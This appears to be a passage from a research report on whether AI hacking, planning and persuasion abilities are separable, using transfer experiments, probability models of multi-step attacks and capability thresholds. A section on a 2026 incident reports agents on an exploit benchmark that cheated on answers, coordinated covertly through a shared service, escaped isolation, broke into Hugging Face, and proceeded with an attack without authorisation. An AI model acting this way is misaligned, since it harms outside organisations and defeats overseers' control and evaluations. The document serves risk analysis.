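Three months later, Opus 5, which had no cyber training, came close to Mythos 5 on several cyber tests. Even if Anthropic did limit Opus 4.7's hacking ability, general progress soon offset that in the Opus line.

### Whether training on mathematics improves other skills

Experiments on transfer test general progress more directly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a downloadable model without post-training, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded it for correct answers without showing it how to reach them.

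| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's coding score by 11 points and its planning score by 55. Coding and planning are useful for hacking and replication, so a developer who wanted only to improve a model's mathematics could also make it more dangerous. But they did not test hacking or persuasion.

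Some of the large gain in planning could come from the model learning to finish with a clear answer, instead of from better planning. Before training, it scored only 10.0% on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage. It probably often failed to reply in the expected form, and mathematics training may have corrected this. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index of gains relative to the starting score, which magnifies the problem. After reinforcement learning, planning accounts for about 87% of the total relative gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics.

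The two training methods also differed in whether coding improved along with mathematics. Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions became worse at coding and far worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast when they evaluated more than 20 other models, and they conclude that gains from reinforcement learning transfer more reliably to other abilities. Whether training can change one ability without changing others therefore depends partly on the training method.

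To explain the contrast, Huan and colleagues measured how much training shifted the models' internal activity. Reinforcement learning shifted it less than imitation did, on mathematics and on other tasks, which may be why it did less damage to existing skills. The smaller shift doesn't show that mathematics and planning use the same parts of the network, because two separate parts could both stay stable. To test that directly, researchers would have to disable a part that mathematics depends on and check whether planning also failed.

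### Specialised knowledge and general skills

The experiments suggest that specialised knowledge is easier to separate than planning or coding. Filtering removed medical knowledge and left knowledge of biology, while training on mathematics improved planning and coding but barely changed the score in medicine. General training also made Opus 5 much better at hacking, even though it included no cyber tasks.

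O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can filter out precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of the training documents. They suggest filtering works less well on broad tendencies because these don't depend on precise knowledge. When they examined models that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text, those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

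Planning is probably more like the tendencies than the facts in this respect. Recipes, novels, proofs and repair manuals all contain examples of planning, and no filter could remove those examples without ruining the model. The same may be true of much of persuasion, since people argue about almost every subject. Replication depends heavily on ordinary computer administration, which customers want. A developer could filter out texts on particular hacking techniques, but it could not filter out programming and still sell a coding agent.

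A developer might not need to remove every ingredient. By the bottleneck rule, a model with excellent planning but no specialist knowledge would be a poor attacker. Removing the knowledge works only if the model cannot get it another way, such as by searching the web or working it out through experiments. Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had written about, so a good enough coding model can produce some of the missing knowledge itself.

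The comparison between knowledge and skill is still largely untested. Neither filtering experiment tried to remove planning or coding, so neither shows that skills are harder to remove. Mathematics training tested adding skills, and its results may not apply to removing them. The filtering experiments also measured what models knew, while the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 5 measured what agents could do, so part of the apparent difference between knowledge and skill may come from the different kinds of test.

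A fairer experiment would train two models on the same general text and code but leave security material out of one. Researchers would then compare them on repairing software, writing exploits, planning and persuasion, with and without web access, and measure how fast the filtered model caught up when trained on the missing material. If the filtered model wrote far fewer exploits but did everything else equally well, specialist knowledge would be a separable part of hacking even in a capable agent. The models in the filtering experiments were too small for this test. It requires two training runs of a model capable enough to write exploits, which few organisations besides the leading developers could pay for.

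## Whether separable abilities make separable dangers

Even if developers could raise or lower an AI system's hacking, planning and persuasion abilities one at a time, the dangers might still arrive together and with little warning, because many serious harms need several abilities at once. Distinct abilities lead to separate dangers only if they combine in certain ways.

### Two models of a harmful act

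The bottleneck rule is the simpler model. For an act that requires n abilities, at levels a₁ to aₙ, it becomes:

performance = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

When a system's two weakest abilities are equally weak, improving only one of them doesn't raise its overall level. A system at level 9 in hacking and 3 in both planning and persuasion stays at level 3 overall if only its planning improves. If a developer raises planning this year and persuasion next year, the planning improvement will seem harmless, and the danger will appear to come from the persuasion improvement alone.

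The other model treats the act as a chain of steps, each with its own chance of success:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The table applies this to a 32-step attack, the length of The Last Ones, with every step equally likely to succeed.

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97.5% | 44% |
| 99% | 72% |

From 80% to 97.5%, the failure rate on the parts halves with each row, but the success rate for the whole attack stays close to zero at 80% and 90% and then climbs steeply. An evaluator who gave each of these models ten attempts would probably see no complete attack at 80% or 90%, about two at 95% and about four at 97.5%.

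OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biology, where "errors compound across steps" in a long series of experiments. OpenAI expects capability to change markedly only once success at each step is fairly high, which is one reason it set a 30% threshold on its protein-binding test.

Visible precursors can therefore still be misleading. Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% is a large gain on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of a complete attack by only about 3 percentage points. Going from 95% to 99% looks minor but raises that chance by 53 points. Tracking only complete attacks gives little warning, and evaluators who track only the steps may relax just as scores level off near the top.

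The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot retry. With one retry at each step, an 80% chance becomes 96%, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.08% to 27%. With two retries at each step, it rises to 77%. Shared causes of failure also help the attacker. If a single factor, such as whether the model understands the network, decides every step, the model completes the attack 80% of the time. But a failed step may alert defenders, who then end the attack.

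In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview 22. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, these averages would imply success rates per step of about 95.3% and 97.6%. Opus 4.6 would then finish 22% of its attacks and Mythos Preview 46%, but Opus 4.6 never finished and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10. Chance could explain these shortfalls, but so could a few steps that are much harder than the rest.

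A single hard step can thus limit the success of a long attack in which every step must succeed. If 31 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 7% of the time. Perfecting the 31 easy steps raises this only to 10%, while improving the hard step to 99% raises it to 72%.

### When an uneven profile is safer

In both models, uneven abilities offer protection when an act requires all of them. A system that succeeds 50% of the time at each of two necessary steps completes both 25% of the time. One that succeeds 90% of the time at one step and 10% at the other has the same average but completes both 9% of the time.

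The comparison reverses if either ability can do harm alone. If each system tries two separate attacks once each, the even system succeeds at least once 75% of the time and the jagged one 91% of the time.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out complex plans across several domains and so depends on people to do what it cannot. Such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with more even abilities. But they also describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system with superhuman skill in one domain lacks the common sense to use it safely and might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences.

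Their argument about catastrophes concerns the floor of a model's abilities more than the peaks. They write that complex catastrophic acts rarely rely on a single narrow skill, because they combine reasoning, coding and domain knowledge. A rising floor may mean that a model is becoming able to combine these. They think it also makes dangerous spikes more likely, because specialised abilities develop more easily when the floor is higher, so they want developers to track both the floor and the spikes.

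No measurements support these arguments yet, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks. The product model supports the point about the floor, because an act can never succeed more often than its least reliable step. The weakest necessary ability is therefore a better guide to whether a complex act will succeed than the strongest one.

### People, tools and other models can fill the gaps

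An AI system's uneven abilities protect people only while nobody else supplies the abilities it lacks. CSIS describes this in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, equipment and access. A criminal group or a state already has some of these, and AI can add some of the others.

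The bottleneck rule extends easily to a team. For each ability, take the level of the most able member, then take the lowest of those levels. The two imaginary models below both have an average level of 5:

| Who acts | Hacking | Planning | Persuasion | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Jagged model alone | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Even model alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person with jagged model | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
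| Person with even model | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The even model is more dangerous when it acts alone, but the jagged model is more dangerous when this person uses it, so models cannot be ranked by danger without specifying who else is involved.

The table is based on the assumption that people and models combine their strengths perfectly, but often they don't. In the experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on the task that was beyond its abilities. A person who can't judge a model's work may not notice that it has failed.

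Some gaps are also hard to fill because they are gaps in materials or practical skill, which a written plan doesn't supply. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of biological tasks. A well-equipped laboratory already has the materials and skill, so the same model may help it much more than it helps a novice. The trial's models are also more than a year old, and a result that is not significant doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

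Misuse and loss of control differ mainly in who fills the gaps in an AI system's abilities. In misuse, a person chooses the goal and can fill those gaps, whereas a system acting against its operators' intentions has to fill them itself. Hacking is therefore more likely to be separable in use when a criminal directs the model than when the model acts alone. For example, a criminal who can already plan and launder money may need only the exploit from the model.

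The distinction weakens if an AI system can recruit help. An agent that persuades or pays people can use their abilities, so persuasion matters more in loss of control than one would expect from AI systems' modest persuasion scores in short conversations. An agent can also turn to other agents for help, as many did in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. No person directed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before it knew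 whose agents were responsible, described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

The agents were trying to pass their tests. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had worked out the expected answers by cheating but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had reached those answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

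The attack took more than hacking skill. An internal research model drove most of it, and OpenAI says the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for capabilities including persistence and collaboration between agents. Some agents looked for flaws, some searched for login credentials, and some coordinated the rest.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concludes that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent risked ruining its own task so that others could learn from the result. A lone agent could not have used what it learned, because its run would have been over.

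METR adds that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents sometimes interfered with one another. In the days METR studied, the agents never found the general method they were looking for to fool the scoring program.

The agents also used persuasion, mostly on each other. Some recruited for risky experiments by pressing agents that had little computing budget left. One agent hesitated because it had no authorisation to attack an outside company, then carried on when another posted a go-ahead. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). A few agents refused to take part.

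The product model helps explain why sharing discoveries matters so much. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a single agent has a 5% chance of getting each one right. Alone, it completes the attack about once in ten trillion attempts. A hundred agents working separately barely improve those odds. But if they share every success, the group gets past a step whenever any one of them does:

group's chance per step = 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

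The group's chance of completing all ten steps is then about 94%. Copies of one model share blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a group can do things that none of its members can do alone, without any member gaining a new ability.

### What earlier tests had shown

OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-5.6 on July 9, the day after the agents began using the message board they relied on for the attack. The document reports strong results for Sol on parts of the problem. In AISI's tests, Sol scored 95% on short expert-level tasks and finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts.

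The results for complete attacks on hardened targets were more reassuring. Sol found flaws and built pieces of exploits, but OpenAI reported that Sol could not carry out such an attack by itself. Irregular found it weak at orchestrating operations and keeping them hidden.

OpenAI concluded in its later technical report that the incident showed agents working together can successfully attack hardened production systems. Their numbers and cooperation may plausibly have made up for what a single agent lacked. However, the comparison with the test results is imperfect because the tests covered Sol, while a different, internal model did most of the damage. Sol agents took part, but the internal model may have been a better attacker. None of the scores above measured what hundreds of agents with different tasks would do once they could talk to one another.

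Warning signs had appeared for cooperation as well as for hacking. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. In late June, staff traced a security alert to agents using such a board in an ExploitGym run, and advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not understand what the communication between agents meant. It discovered only afterwards that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during the training of a model that contributed to the attack.

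This counts against the forecast that dangers will arrive with usable warning. People had seen each component ability, but early signs of one ability are of limited use as a warning unless someone asks what it could do in combination with others.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Two systems with the same capability profile can therefore pose very different risks of loss of control.

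### Separate thresholds and joint ones

Developers mostly set capability thresholds one risk domain at a time, and they have good reason to continue. They need to know what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Filters that block requests for exploits do little about questions on biological viruses, so a combined rating for GPT-6 Astra would not show which protections the model needs. CSIS likewise recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening.

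Separate thresholds also suit misuse, because a person who can supply everything else may need only one strong ability from an AI system. Morris and colleagues warn that anyone who tracked only a system's weakest abilities could be surprised by its strongest ones. Joint thresholds multiply quickly. Six abilities make 15 pairs and 20 sets of three, and realistic tests of every combination would be impractical.

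Existing thresholds cover some combinations of abilities within a domain. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, for example, refer to whole attacks, which take planning as well as technical skill. But thresholds can miss combinations across domains. Suppose a developer sets its thresholds for hacking, persuasion and replication at level 8, where each becomes dangerous by itself, but some harmful act needs only level 6 in each. A model at level 7 in all three can commit the act without crossing any threshold.

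The developer could lower every threshold to 6. That would work well if one core ability set all three levels, because a model that reached 6 in one would have reached 6 in the others. If the abilities are distinct, the lower thresholds would flag many models that are good at hacking and poor at everything else, and the developer would hold them back needlessly. A joint threshold, which applies only when all three levels reach 6, avoids this. So anyone who believes that dangerous competences are distinct skills has more reason to want joint thresholds, although people usually use that belief to argue for treating each danger separately.

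A joint threshold could trigger further testing instead of immediate restrictions. For example, when a model came close to two or more separate thresholds, the developer would have to test whether it could complete, without human help, a whole task that needed all the abilities involved. Current tests don't fully cover such tasks. Zero Energy tests a whole network attack but not persuasion, while RepliBench tests the skills behind replication separately.

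OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation that involves tools. This threshold is based on general capability, not on capability in a particular risk domain. OpenAI also says that its framework required safeguards for Astra, even for use inside the company, because the model combined cyber capabilities with the ability to act autonomously.

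The product model also gives defenders some help. According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and OpenAI places safeguards along the whole chain. In the 32-step example, a barrier that cuts one step's chance of success from 99% to 10% cuts the chance of a complete attack from 72% to 7%. But if agents can make 20 independent attempts at that step and share the first success, the attack succeeds about 64% of the time. A threshold for autonomous harm should therefore specify how many agents take part in the test, whether they can communicate, and how capable each one is.
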